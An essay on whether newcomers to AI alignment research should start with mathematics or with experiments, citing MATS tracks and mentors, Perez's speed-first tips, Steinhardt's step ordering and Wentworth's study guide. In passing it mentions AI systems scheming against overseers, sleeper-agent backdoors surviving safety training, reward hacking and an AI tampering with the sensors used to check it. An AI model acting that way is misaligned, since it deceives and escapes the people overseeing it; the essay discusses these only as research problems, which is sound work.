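# Whether junior alignment researchers should start with theory or empirical work

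## The choice a newcomer faces

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. The concern is that an AI system could pursue aims its developers never wanted and, if capable enough, do irreversible damage. People come to the field from software, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and many soon hear conflicting advice. Some senior researchers tell them to run experiments on language models right away and learn the rest as they go. Others tell them to learn a lot of mathematics first because, in their view, nobody yet knows how to state the hardest problems, let alone test answers to them.

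*AI safety technical research*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, places most of the field on a spectrum from empirical alignment research to alignment theory. Empirical research mainly involves running experiments on real models, today mostly large language models, while theory is done mainly by proof and argument. Agent foundations is the part of alignment theory that tries to describe agents (their goals, beliefs, decisions and trust in one another) in mathematics general enough to cover AI systems that don't exist yet. Newcomers can easily mistake it for the whole of theory, and those who do will misjudge what many theorists do from week to week.

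### What people do all day

Empirical work is mostly programming. A researcher picks a question about a model, writes code to investigate it, looks at the results, changes something and runs the code again. MATS, a fellowship of ten to twelve weeks that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, describes empirical work as training models, probing them, fine-tuning them and measuring the effects. One common project is to build a "model organism", a model that researchers train to have some flaw, such as a secret loyalty to one person, so that they can study the flaw and practise detecting it. A finished project is usually a paper, a set of tests that others can run on their own models, or a piece of open-source software.

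A small experiment can refute an idea the same day. But such a quick experiment tests a narrow claim about a particular model, and even a clean result on today's models may not hold for much more capable ones.

Agent foundations is about as far from empirical work as technical research can be. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair, who works in the field, describes spending his days reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He writes that he has never once thought "what I need now is to run an experiment". His reason is that he wants to understand powerful agents, which haven't been built, would be dangerous to build just for the data, and in his view don't show up in current models. He compares the work to the early theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out before anyone had a general-purpose electronic computer. A result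 in this field is a definition that picks out the right concept, or a theorem about that concept.

Altair may find an error in a proof within an afternoon, but a mistaken definition is harder to detect, because it can be consistent and support elegant theorems while describing nothing that anyone will ever build. A self-described outsider to AI safety raised this problem in the comments on his post. The commenter argued that humans and current models are both somewhat agentic, that the models are cheap to query, and that if a theory has no bearing on either, there is little reason to trust it about the first dangerous systems. Another commenter answered that Turing machines, information theory and several of Galileo's concepts came largely from thinking. The first replied that those ideas earned acceptance only after scientists had checked them against observation.

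Both commenters have a point about the history, but the practical lesson for a newcomer is narrower. Altair checks his ideas by searching the literature and talking to other researchers, so a beginner in agent foundations depends on other people for much of the correction that an experimenter gets from testing a model.

Other theorists find out sooner when an idea fails. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022), by Mark Xu, describes a routine for such work. Xu co-wrote the report that posed the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge" (getting an AI system to report what it knows even where people can't check). In his routine, the theorist decides what should happen in some realistic situation, builds a toy version simple enough to work through by hand, proposes an algorithm that does the right thing in the toy version, and then looks for a case that breaks it.

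One of Xu's own toy cases shows how quickly this can go. Two cameras watch a diamond. Each camera shows a diamond either if the diamond is there (d) or if someone has hacked that camera (h₁ or h₂):

- camera 1 = d OR h₁
- camera 2 = d OR h₂

The theorist wants a rule that reports whether the diamond is really there. "Report a diamond when both cameras show one" fails, because two hacked cameras would satisfy it. If a single hack, h, controls both cameras, each camera's formula becomes "d OR h", where d means the diamond is present. Since d and h are interchangeable, the formulas can't distinguish a real diamond from a hack. In a few lines of logic, the theorist has learned that no rule based on this structure alone will work, and can now ask more precisely what the real situation contains that the toy version leaves out.

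Xu would start to worry after about three days spent on one step in isolation, and he expects a theorist to be able to show concrete progress every few days or weeks. He concedes that good feedback from the real world is harder to get in theory than in experiments. But his routine regularly produces small refutations, which is a good deal more feedback than most people imagine a lone genius getting.

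Theorists can also study real neural networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants a theory of training that can forecast when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, that is, to work covertly against its overseers, so that developers could step in before training finishes. Someone working on that can compare predictions with actual training runs, so the feedback they get is closer to an experimenter's than to Altair's, even if they spend most of their time on equations.

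### How long "starting" lasts

The advice concerns roughly the first 6 to 24 months of learning and early projects, not the choice of a career. MATS reports that about three quarters of its fellows go on from the main programme to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so someone who does both spends between eight and fifteen months on their first serious research. Preparing for such a programme takes extra time. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move over from other quantitative fields in under a year, while others may need several years to build the skills.

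People also switch between theory and empirical work later. 80,000 Hours mentions leading an empirical project as one way into theory, and many mathematicians move from theory to empirical work. But the first year or two determines which skills a person can show in their next application and which senior people know their work.

### The two tracks at MATS

Applicants to the Autumn 2026 round of MATS, which ran in Berkeley and London from 28 September to 4 December, faced an unusually explicit choice between theory and empirical work. They first chose among seven broad "tracks", including Empirical and Theory. Those who advanced then chose "streams", each a group of fellows working under one mentor or team on a shared agenda. MATS set no limit on the number of tracks or streams a person could try for, so applicants did not have to commit to either kind of work at the outset.

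For its empirical track, MATS required above all that applicants could design their own tests of deep learning models, such as language models, carry them out, and quickly use what they found to decide what to try next. MATS also wanted solid Python, with and without AI coding tools, some comfort with the tools for running models at moderate scale, and a sense of which experiments are worth running. Applicants had to be able to explain why a line of work would reduce the risks from frontier AI and not just lead to a publication. MATS gave little weight to education and seniority, and past fellows have ranged from undergraduates to senior people from industry. It calls this its largest track and "the most common entry point into technical AI safety research".

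The theory track was for people with "serious mathematical maturity", meaning ease with proofs, definitions and abstract reasoning, whatever topics they had studied. MATS wanted them to be patient with problems where finding the right formalization is part of the work. It listed research independence as essential because theory questions are open-ended and the fellow has to supply the direction. It also warned that theory takes longer to produce results, and expected many fellows to still be refining theirs after the programme ended.

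The tracks differ less in credentials than they seem to. For theory applicants too, MATS puts less weight on background than on a demonstrated ability to do hard formal work, preferably in writing that the selectors can read. The requirement for independence is harder to meet. Junior researchers typically work on projects that a mentor has defined, and they learn to choose projects by doing that for a while. Theory applicants need some of this judgment when they apply. Beginners who want to enter this way therefore need an earlier chance to become independent, though this doesn't show that they should avoid theory.

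### What mentors ask for

The track descriptions are averages, and the individual streams spread widely around them.

Abram Demski works on when one agent can justifiably trust another, starting with an agent trusting itself, which he says is already difficult. He thinks experiments generalize poorly here because an intelligent agent can break an otherwise reliable pattern, often on purpose. In his MATS entry for Autumn 2026, he described an applicant's quality of fit as "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill", though he said someone excellent at one and nearly lacking the other "could be an OK fit". He predicts that the philosopher would struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, while the mathematician might not see which assumptions and theorems are worth having.

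MATS's *Abram Demski* page from an earlier round also listed reading and writing proofs as essential, along with some fluency in probability and expected utility theory. Demski preferred but did not require familiarity with logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, tries to explain mechanistically why neural networks behave as they do. It asked applicants for a strong mathematical background and mathematical maturity. Its fellows work in its offices, meet with a mentor for at least an hour a week, sometimes two or three, and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. Someone who likes mathematics but dreads isolation would find this very different from self-directed work in agent foundations.

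Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind's alignment team and OpenAI's governance team, set no required qualifications for his fellows. He works on agents that model, threaten or merge with one another, and wants people capable of "very clear and curious thinking", however they show it. On MATS's *Richard Ngo* page, he suggests great blog posts or creative projects as evidence, and adds that the best candidates probably have something interesting to say about his existing work. His fellows choose their own topics. One recent project treated a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game, with interests that only partly coincide. This still isn't an easy way in, because applicants are judged on whether they can think of something worth saying, which has no syllabus, rather than on what they have studied.

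The eleven mentors from the AI company Anthropic share one large stream. They include Ethan Perez, the clearest advocate of starting with many quick experiments. On MATS's *Anthropic* page, the mentors describe the fellow they want as "generally someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". They pitch projects at the start, and fellows may pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try projects before submitting their preferences. From the second week, each fellow has an assigned project, and whoever pitched it is the main mentor and makes the decisions at key milestones.

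All these mentors want fellows to choose a focus early. Demski aims to settle on a topic by the second week, and George Robinson, a number theorist who used to work at the Alignment Research Center, expects fellows to be on a single problem by the third, according to MATS's *George Robinson* page. They differ more in who thinks of the problem. An Anthropic fellow can take a ready-made one from an experienced researcher, whereas Ngo's fellows largely have to find their own.

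### Streams that do both

Several streams don't fit the division between theory and empirical work. The nonprofit Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that uses geometry to study models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Its two mentors, Dan Murfet (a university mathematician until 2025) and Jesse Hoogland (who trained in physics), take fellows to run experiments, such as testing whether a model can be made to forget something, and to write proofs, such as showing that a sampling method converges. Most projects involve both. Their MATS page, *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, lists experience in machine-learning engineering and earlier research in any field as requirements for the empirical side, and earlier research in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science for the theoretical side. By default they look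 for publications. In this case at least, work that combines theory and experiment is harder for a complete beginner to enter than the empirical track as MATS describes it.

Another group of mentors studies how an AI system could prove that its outputs are correct. They mainly contribute definitions and constructions, but they test their intuitions on frontier models and tiny "fruit-fly" models. They say in the MATS listing that their papers "often pair a theorem with an experiment". A third group builds simplified mathematical models of training failures such as reward hacking, where an AI system learns to score well without doing the intended task. These mentors ask for a background in statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics, and MATS listed their stream under both tracks.

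A newcomer can learn to write proofs and run small experiments in the same year, and a few mentors would like that. But time is limited, and most advisers have a view about which skill should come first.

### Whose path the advice describes

John Wentworth, an independent researcher on agency, opens his *Study Guide* (2021) by saying that alignment researchers make "wildly different recommendations on paths into the field", and that these usually correlate with the paths they took themselves. This applies to nearly everyone quoted on this subject, and Wentworth says it applies to him too. His guide, with its long list of courses and textbooks, largely reflects what he did, and he thinks it is useful for people who want to do his sort of research.

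This is one well-placed person's impression, and he offers no survey to back it, but it is plausible. The advisers may still be unbiased. Wentworth notes that the recommendations also correlate with the kind of alignment work people do, and a path that suits experiments on language models may be bad preparation for a theory of agency. Some bias still seems likely, because people who followed a path without success rarely give advice about it later.

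Before judging a recommendation, it helps to know whom it is for. Perez leads a team of experimenters at an AI company. Wentworth wrote *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) for people who already had the technical skills and wanted to set their own agenda. He thought those skills probably meant graduate-level education, though not necessarily a PhD. Finding the right way to frame the problem is a central part of the job in this field. Wentworth quit his work as a data scientist in late 2018 and had his first grant about a year later. He guessed that someone with the same background who knew from the start where they were going might need only a few months.

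## The case for starting with experiments

Ethan Perez's tips for empirical alignment research, which he published in February 2024, grew out of advice he had given to people on his own projects. They are unusually specific about what a mentor wants from a beginner. Perez lists what his strongest collaborators do well and gives each item a rough weight:

| What he looks for | Weight | What doing well looks like |
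|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 45% | Discusses an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked |
| Getting things to work | 25% | Finds out why a method is failing, fixes it, and chooses good next steps between meetings |
| Day-to-day direction | 10% | Proposes better experiments for the coming week than the supervisor would |
| High-level direction | 10% | Works out which research questions matter, alone or by filtering other people's ideas |
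| Communication | 5% | Makes plots and messages that others understand quickly |
| Other | 5% | Varies; includes helping teammates and taking feedback well |

Speed and getting things to work make up 70% of the total, and direction makes up 20%. Perez would like a researcher to bring more results to the weekly meeting than can be discussed in an hour.

He admits the bar is high. He began to meet some of these criteria only after about five years of research, and six months in he was still bad at implementing things quickly. But he thinks most people can do well on them after 6 to 18 months of trying, because he believes they depend much more on deliberate practice than on talent. He may be right about the people he works with, but many of them came through selective fellowships such as MATS, so his estimate may be too optimistic for newcomers in general.

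### From a chat window to a training run

Perez tells collaborators to try the cheapest version of an idea first and to skip a step only for a very strong reason. His order is roughly this:

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to several models in an ordinary chat window, rewriting the prompt whenever a mistake shows what was unclear.
2. Put a few examples of good answers into the prompt ("few-shot" prompting), first 1 to 10 written by hand, then as many as will fit from an existing dataset.
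3. Use best-of-N sampling: have the model answer N times and keep the answer that a second model scores highest.
4. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour wanted.
5. Use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. Perez treats this as a last resort because it is slow and needs complicated code.

An example from Perez's own work shows how the early steps can save time. In a conversation about choosing projects, Perez, Sleight and Balesni discuss a set of tests for bad tendencies in models, such as a stated wish for power. Perez was paying a company to have people write the test questions, and each round took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators he would have a language model write them instead. By the end of the weekend he had working tests, and the method could produce hundreds.

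Once a project is under way, Perez wants experiments to take no more than about 16 hours, so that the researcher can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and spend the day preparing the next. To stay under the limit, he suggests using a smaller model, testing on 1,000 examples or even 300, and trying best-of-N sampling before reinforcement learning.

He gives reading papers low priority because he thinks a researcher usually learns more from another experiment. He makes exceptions for the start of a project, for a new paper that bears directly on the work, and for topics with a large relevant literature. He reached this view by trying both extremes. Early on he would read for a month before choosing a project, and later he nearly gave up reading because so little of it seemed relevant. By the time of the interview, he recommended spending perhaps a day finding out whether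 a topic has a literature worth knowing.

Some of Perez's tips are out of date. He suggests substituting GPT-3.5 for GPT-4, or a 7-billion-parameter Llama model for a 65-billion-parameter one, and all four models are now obsolete. He chose his sampling settings for models that answered straight away, but frontier models now reason at length first, which also makes it harder to save time by keeping outputs short. Coding agents now do much of the implementation that a fast researcher did by hand in early 2024. His advice on the order of trials has held up better than his settings, because a chat message is still far cheaper than a training run.

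### Finding out early that a plan won't work

Perez borrows the reasoning for this order from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Most projects have several parts that must all succeed, and people like to begin with the easy ones. That effort is wasted if a hard part later fails. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt (2018) recommends reducing uncertainty as quickly as possible.

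An illustrative case, with invented numbers, shows how much the order can matter. Step A takes 1 day and fails 60% of the time. Step B takes 10 days and fails 20% of the time. The project needs both, and the researcher stops at the first failure. The expected time is:

- A first: 1 + (0.4 × 10) = 5 days
- B first: 10 + (0.8 × 1) = 10.8 days

The chance of success is 32% either way. Doing A first saves 5.8 days on average, because six times out of ten the researcher never has to start B.

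With many steps, there are too many possible orders to compare one by one. Steinhardt instead assumes that failure is equally likely to appear at any moment during a step. If a step takes time T and succeeds with probability p, its failure rate is −ln(p)/T, and the researcher should start with the step that has the highest rate. Here A's rate is about 0.92 per day and B's is about 0.02, so both methods put A first.

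One of Steinhardt's examples has a half-hour task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance. If failures show up only at the end of a task, doing the short one first saves more time on average (24 minutes against 18), but the failure-rate method puts the long one slightly ahead. Steinhardt says his numbers are made up and that nobody can estimate such things well in practice, so I don't expect the method to settle close cases.

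Researchers gain more by learning whether a step is feasible before completing it. Before spending days preparing a large dataset, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and read some of them. If one component of a system is hard to build, the researcher can substitute a version that cheats, for instance by looking up the right answers, and see whether the rest of the system would be any good even with that help. Perez's chat window serves the same purpose.

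Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before he worked this way, and then finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also helped. This is only one person's experience, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

The arithmetic doesn't favour experiments over mathematics, either. Steinhardt applies the same rule to proofs, advising researchers to look for a counterexample to an intermediate claim before trying to prove it. Mark Xu's routine for theorists similarly includes a search for cases that break a proposed algorithm. Experiments on language models have the advantage only where a model's behaviour can answer the question, and there they can take very little effort.

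Steinhardt also warns that a failed experiment is weak evidence against an idea on its own, because the researcher may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. Someone who runs twenty experiments without asking why they failed could learn less than someone who runs five and looks into the failures.

### What quick feedback does for a beginner

The argument for starting with experiments is that beginners have many bad ideas, which experiments expose quickly. Running a lot of experiments also builds research taste, the learned ability to judge which questions and approaches are worthwhile. Until beginners have that ability, a mentor can choose the direction. Most of the technical work that alignment needs is also empirical, so beginners who run experiments are practising the kind of work that is needed.

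Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, makes the point about bad ideas from his own mistakes in "Touch reality as soon as possible", one of the posts he collected in *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*. Around the start of 2017 he spent a month on a neural network built around the tree structure of sentences, mostly tidying code. The idea was wrong, and he thinks he would have found this out much sooner by running small tests.

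Chan lost several months to another project, which relied on Bayesian neural networks. These networks are meant to represent their own uncertainty, and he trusted them because well-known professors had published impressive results. An engineer later found that many of the algorithms, including the one Chan's project used, often failed on toy problems. So an early experiment can also protect a beginner from other people's mistakes.

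Chan counts proving new, non-trivial theorems about an idea as touching reality, so his advice leaves room for mathematical work. He also describes an opposite mistake, which he associates with academia and industry, of being too reluctant to form a detailed picture of why a system behaves as it does. He warns readers of the collection that the reverse of his advice may suit some of them better. By December 2024 he no longer actively recommended the post, partly because the AI safety community had moved so far towards empirical work.

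Scott Emmons raised a problem with quick tests. In deep learning, an improvement on a toy problem often disappears on a realistic one. He suggests keeping the experiment simple but running it on a real model, which is close to what Perez does.

In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual work has no use until someone turns it into code or theorems, and to expect to do that themselves. His main exception is threat modelling, the study of how AI might cause a catastrophe, though he finds most of that too vague to be useful.

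Ngo thinks that people from mathematics and physics often overestimate how much they must learn before starting deep learning research. In his view, first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough, and coding matters much more. He also advises against planning to think about solutions only at a high level, but someone proving theorems follows that advice as well as someone writing programs does. He calls alignment theory worth pursuing because a partial success on such basic problems could matter a great deal, although he wasn't optimistic about any of the directions he listed. His advice is therefore a strong case against purely high-level thinking, but a weaker one against starting with mathematics.

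Perez excludes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, from his advice. Neel Nanda, who mentors MATS fellows in that area, gives newcomers a similar plan in his 2025 guide. He assumes they already know basic Python and some machine learning, and advises them to spend at most a month on the essentials, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, he suggests longer work in sprints of one or two weeks. If two hours on an approach have taught them nothing, he recommends trying another.

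Nanda argues that beginners get feedback much faster on some skills than on others. They can find out within minutes whether a piece of code works, but may need months to find out whether a research problem was worth choosing. He therefore tells beginners not to worry about research taste at first, and to take a problem from a mentor or extend an existing paper.

The claim that repetition builds taste is more plausible for small choices than for large ones. Someone who runs a hundred experiments will probably get better at choosing the next one, as Perez says, but may have seen only one or two research directions succeed or fail in that time. Nanda warns that novices often become confident in a direction before they can recognise a bad one.

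Nanda's own field offers an example. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that researchers use to separate a model's internal activity into interpretable parts. They inspired many papers making small improvements, including some of his. He now calls that line of work a fad, though he still thinks the method is a useful tool. Researchers could test each improvement fairly quickly, but they took much longer to learn that the method wasn't the breakthrough many had hoped for.

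### Who chooses the direction

Perez says that choosing a project matters but is a separate subject from his tips. He gives execution more weight for junior collaborators because he often sets the direction himself, so the 45% for speed reflects that division of labour. A beginner who copies this working style without a mentor may get very fast at answering unimportant questions.

In the interview with Sleight and Balesni, Perez describes two ways of choosing what to work on. Working top-down, he starts with a problem and looks for an approach. Working bottom-up, he pursues something that seems to work or looks interesting, and figures out along the way what it might be good for.

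His example of the bottom-up way concerns situational awareness, which includes whether a model knows it is being trained or tested. He had an idea for a question, tried it on some models and got interesting answers, so he carried on. He knew that other people cared about the topic, but he hadn't ranked it against the alternatives. Since a trial like this may take a few hours, he doesn't lose much if the topic turns out to be unimportant.

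After about a day of experiments, Perez writes up the results and the motivation and asks other researchers for comments. He says the most useful criticism of a project plan is often that the work wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded, and he couldn't have learned that from more experiments. He also says he doesn't have "particularly strong or great alignment intuitions", and that being at Anthropic has helped because his colleagues are drawn to interesting problems. A beginner working alone lacks both the colleagues and the comments, and Perez says the pure bottom-up approach will probably work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor guides them.

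He also says some projects need more thought before the first experiment. One was the "sleeper agents" paper, which found that standard safety training sometimes fails to remove hidden behaviour from a model. During that project, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which kinds of flawed model would be worth building. It was unclear what would be scientifically interesting, and a model's answers couldn't resolve that.

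Miranda (2026), who teaches research skills in a Stanford computer science course, distinguishes choosing which uncertainty to tackle first (the "vector") from tackling it quickly ("velocity"). He writes, "Pick the wrong vector and velocity does not save you", but thinks researchers need both. This fits Perez's arrangement as long as the mentor chooses well.

### Is most of the work empirical?

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known version of this premise in an online discussion in 2022. She expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to be empirical, measured either by hours of work or by credit for lowering the risk. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research. The main exception was the work of the Alignment Research Center, which she noted her husband had founded.

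Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought empirical alignment research over the previous five years had mostly made AI systems more capable and had achieved almost nothing on alignment, except possibly through work on making models transparent. He was more willing to accept that a lot of empirical work would be needed eventually.

Cotra replied that experimental work may be valuable even when the resulting papers teach readers little, because the people who do it gain skills and tools that they will need later. For example, if AI systems can learn to point out dangerous flaws in one another's answers, developers would want that technique to work well by the time they have very capable models, and somebody has to take the dull first steps. She wasn't sure how valuable the existing projects were, even by this standard.

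I find her reply persuasive as a reason to do some empirical work early, but it doesn't show that everyone should start there. A field that needs mostly experimenters may still need a few people who begin with mathematics. Cotra's preference for experimenters also applied only among researchers who already shared her view of the overall problem. She thought much empirical work was less exciting than it could be because the people doing it often focused on less central difficulties, which implies that learning to run experiments isn't enough.

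### Ideas or execution

One commenter on the interview with Sleight and Balesni judged Perez's project selection much more harshly. The commenter summarised his method as starting from "what seems quick and easy" and paying attention to what other people talk about, and argued that it would reliably produce publications but have almost no effect on what happens, since someone else would probably have done similar work anyway. John Wentworth uses the term "streetlighting" for working on a problem because it is easy, whether or not it matters most.

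Perez conceded that the bottom-up approach is controversial among alignment researchers on the forum, and that people who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on choosing projects. He also said he sometimes works top-down, as he did on sleeper agents. But he thinks there are somewhat promising research agendas with too few people working on them, and that someone who executes quickly could double the good work on one of them. Anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor, or already get more attention than they deserve, should choose projects differently.

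He guessed that people disagreed partly over how much progress in alignment is limited by a shortage of ideas, and how much by a shortage of people to carry them out. He recommended a blog post on scientific credit by the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers as a guide to which kind of work would add more. Dettmers (2017) holds that an idea, its communication and its implementation are equally important. That view is about credit for past work, and it doesn't tell a newcomer which of the three alignment is short of now.

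The answer also affects what beginners should practise. If there are good untested ideas, a beginner who learns to run experiments quickly can be useful within months. If most existing ideas are wrong, the same beginner will help show that some of them fail, which has some value, but someone still has to come up with better ones. Steinhardt's experience suggests that a researcher can move from the first situation to the second. Once he had learned to rule out bad ideas early, he found that he was usually short of new ideas to try, and that implementing them no longer held him back.

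## The case for starting with mathematics

Advisers who tell beginners to learn mathematics first mostly think that alignment is short of ideas and that more people running experiments won't fix this. John Wentworth, the most prolific of them, believes nobody yet understands the central problems of alignment, so there is no standard method for a beginner to learn and apply. He argues in *Study Guide* that if the field's existing tools were enough, we would already understand these problems, so the missing tools have to come from other fields.

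Wentworth later explained that a researcher usually notices that part of the alignment problem resembles something they already know how to analyse, such as a market or a living cell, and tries the tools that work there. Someone who doesn't know those tools won't see the resemblance. He therefore wants researchers to learn many tools, which takes years.

An aspiring theorist asked more than 20 AI safety researchers how to move into theory, and almost all agreed that people can learn basic machine learning as they go but usually need concentrated study to learn mathematics. Mathematicians rarely struggle with machine learning, but people without mathematical training often struggle with linear algebra. This is a reason to start with mathematics only for someone who will need it, and Richard Ngo thinks deep learning research requires little.

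### How much mathematics, and which kind

*Study Guide* recommends breadth over depth. Wentworth thinks the first course or two in a subject teach people which questions to ask and which tools exist, and that later courses add less. His list includes linear algebra, differential equations, probability, information theory, economics, game theory and biology, as well as statistical mechanics, which he regrets not taking as an undergraduate. His rule for choosing subjects is "be able to model anything". If someone couldn't describe a system mathematically even in principle, he advises them to study a field that has good tools for it.

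He suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them. He also wants people to get some hands-on experience with machine learning, building as much as possible from scratch, because he treats current AI systems, like biology and economics, as a source of data about agency.

Wentworth's study guide is a lot of work. He went through three textbooks and four courses on linear algebra and linear systems before he felt he had learned the subject well. He says nobody needs to study everything on the list, and that each subject gives a person more ideas to draw on. One commenter likened following the guide to designing your own doctorate, and thought beginners would progress faster with a mentor who told them what they needed. Another wrote four years later that they had studied roughly this list. They had enjoyed it and found it useful for modelling the world,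 but still didn't know whether it would help them improve the world.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on agent foundations, wrote *Fixed Point Exercises* (2018) for people who kept asking him what to study. His first answer is that he found the introductory class in every subfield of mathematics helpful and the later classes much less so. His second is to learn enough to understand all the fixed point theorems, which is nearly the same advice because those theorems appear throughout mathematics.

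Garrabrant and Wentworth would give students opposite advice about taking a first course in topology. In the comments on his guide, Wentworth recommends skipping the introductory classes in analysis, abstract algebra and topology, because they spend a lot of time on dull material and intermediate classes review the useful parts anyway. A commenter pointed out that at most universities these are among the hardest courses in a mathematics degree. Wentworth conceded that his own college was probably unusual and suggested that students elsewhere go straight to graduate courses, though he added that this isn't for everyone. Their advice probably differs because Garrabrant's research uses theorems from topology and logic directly, while Wentworth mostly wants to model real systems.

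Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research programme on the mathematics of learning agents, thinks most contributors should have skills and knowledge at PhD level or above. She has a strong physics background but doesn't require others to have one. She has plenty of room for strong mathematicians who can make progress on fairly concrete problems, even if they contribute little to the philosophy. Abram Demski, by contrast, multiplies mathematical and philosophical skill when he judges an applicant's fit.

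Kosoy also criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that first promoted agent foundations and used to pay her. She thinks it made too little use of existing work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. If she is right, studying those fields first could save a beginner from reinventing parts of them.

The researchers who advised the aspiring theorist mostly thought people didn't need the deepest parts of graduate mathematics. The write-up of their advice gives the example of Garrabrant, whose work in logic relied on relatively standard concepts. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kosoy, because a PhD also provides years of practice at proving new things.

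Learning to read the research may take less time. A reader of *Fixed Point Exercises* asked how long a decent programmer with basic algebra and statistics, studying two hours a day, would need to understand a technical MIRI paper. Someone replied that they had been in that position at the start of the year and could now work through logical induction, which Demski likes his applicants to know.

### What a fixed point theorem does

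A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. Fixed points are useful for thinking about agents because an agent's predictions can affect what it is predicting.

Here is an invented example. A traffic agency publishes the probability p that a bridge will be jammed tomorrow. Some drivers see the forecast and stay at home, so the true probability becomes:

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

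If the agency forecasts 0%, the true probability is 90%. If it forecasts 90%, the true probability is 36%. Each forecast is wrong because of how drivers respond to it. An accurate forecast has to equal the probability that it produces:

- p = 0.9 − 0.6p
- 1.6p = 0.9
- p = 0.5625

So 56.25% is the only forecast that remains true once people have read it.

Now suppose the agency doesn't know the formula, only that the true probability changes continuously with the forecast. If it forecasts 0%, the true probability can't be lower than the forecast. If it forecasts 100%, the true probability can't be higher. The true probability must therefore equal the forecast at some value from 0% to 100%, because a continuous curve can't get from one side of a line to the other without meeting it. So an accurate forecast exists, whatever the details of the drivers' behaviour.

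If drivers' response to the forecast isn't continuous, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose everyone drives if the forecast chance of a jam is below 50%, which makes a jam certain, and everyone stays at home otherwise. Then no forecast is accurate, and the agency would waste its time looking for a better one. It would have to change the problem. For example, if a single coin toss decided whether everyone drove or stayed at home when the forecast was exactly 50%, then a forecast of 50% would be accurate.

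The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the accurate forecast or to tell whether there is only one. When a forecast of a bank run can cause the run, 0% and 100% may both be accurate, and an agent's designer would need another reason to prefer one. Other theorems are more helpful. In the bridge example, each change in the forecast changes the true probability by only 0.6 times as much. An agency that starts at 50% and keeps publishing the corrected figure will therefore get 60%, 54%, 57.6% and so on, approaching 56.25%.

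The *Fixed Points* series, which begins with Garrabrant's post, has about 30 exercises. They cover theorems based on continuity, theorems based on repeated correction, and "diagonal" theorems, which rely on giving a program its own code as input. Researchers at MIRI used a continuity theorem to construct logical inductors, and diagonal arguments to study whether an agent can trust its own reasoning. The mathematics rarely goes much beyond a first course in each subject.

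The bridge argument works however the agency makes its forecasts. That generality appeals to people who want to understand AI systems that nobody has built yet. But the argument can't establish whether a particular system will look for the accurate forecast or find it.

### Work that more people can't speed up

Nate Soares of MIRI gives a reason for some people to start on theory early. He says that many people can mostly study current models' behavior in parallel, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds mostly has to happen in sequence, with each step building on the one before. In the worst case, finding those concepts may take a new generation of researchers who grow up with a half-right theory and see what is wrong with it.

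In his toy model, the step-by-step research takes 25 years and human-level AI is 26 years away. Anything that makes that AI arrive two years sooner leaves only 24 years, so the research doesn't finish in time, even if people complete 900 researcher-years of the other kind. He offered this mainly as an argument against speeding up AI development to make alignment research easier. The model also suggests that a field that neglects theory now can't make up for it later by hiring more people.

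For an individual beginner, the same arithmetic can be a reason not to start with mathematics. If 25 years of work remain and AI arrives in ten, adding one person who still has several years of textbooks ahead of them won't get the work done in time. Soares thought human-level AI was probably less than decades away. He was too pessimistic about agent foundations to want everyone working on it, but he wanted more people there because so few were trying. AI systems that can settle famous open problems may now speed up the proofs, but it is less clear that they will speed up the search for the right concepts.

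### Looking where the light is

Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers are like the drunk man in an old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight, although he lost them in the park, because the light is better there. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he assumes this is true, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and tries to explain how the field got this way.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a project. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the reporting problem that Mark Xu helped to pose. She learns why it is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth says Bob has made no progress on any problem that is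 likely to matter, but his output is much easier to measure than his effect on humanity's survival.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and funders continue to support only those with results after six months. If 4% of the first group and 80% of the second have results, the field is left with 2 people on hard problems and 40 on easy ones.

Wentworth accepts that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones. His story can explain why there are so many Bobs, but it doesn't show that their work is useless.

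A third character, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which is the same difficulty as the hacked cameras in Xu's toy case. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without accurate sensors. She can't see where to begin, so she goes back to something easier and justifies it afterwards, which Wentworth calls "flinching away".

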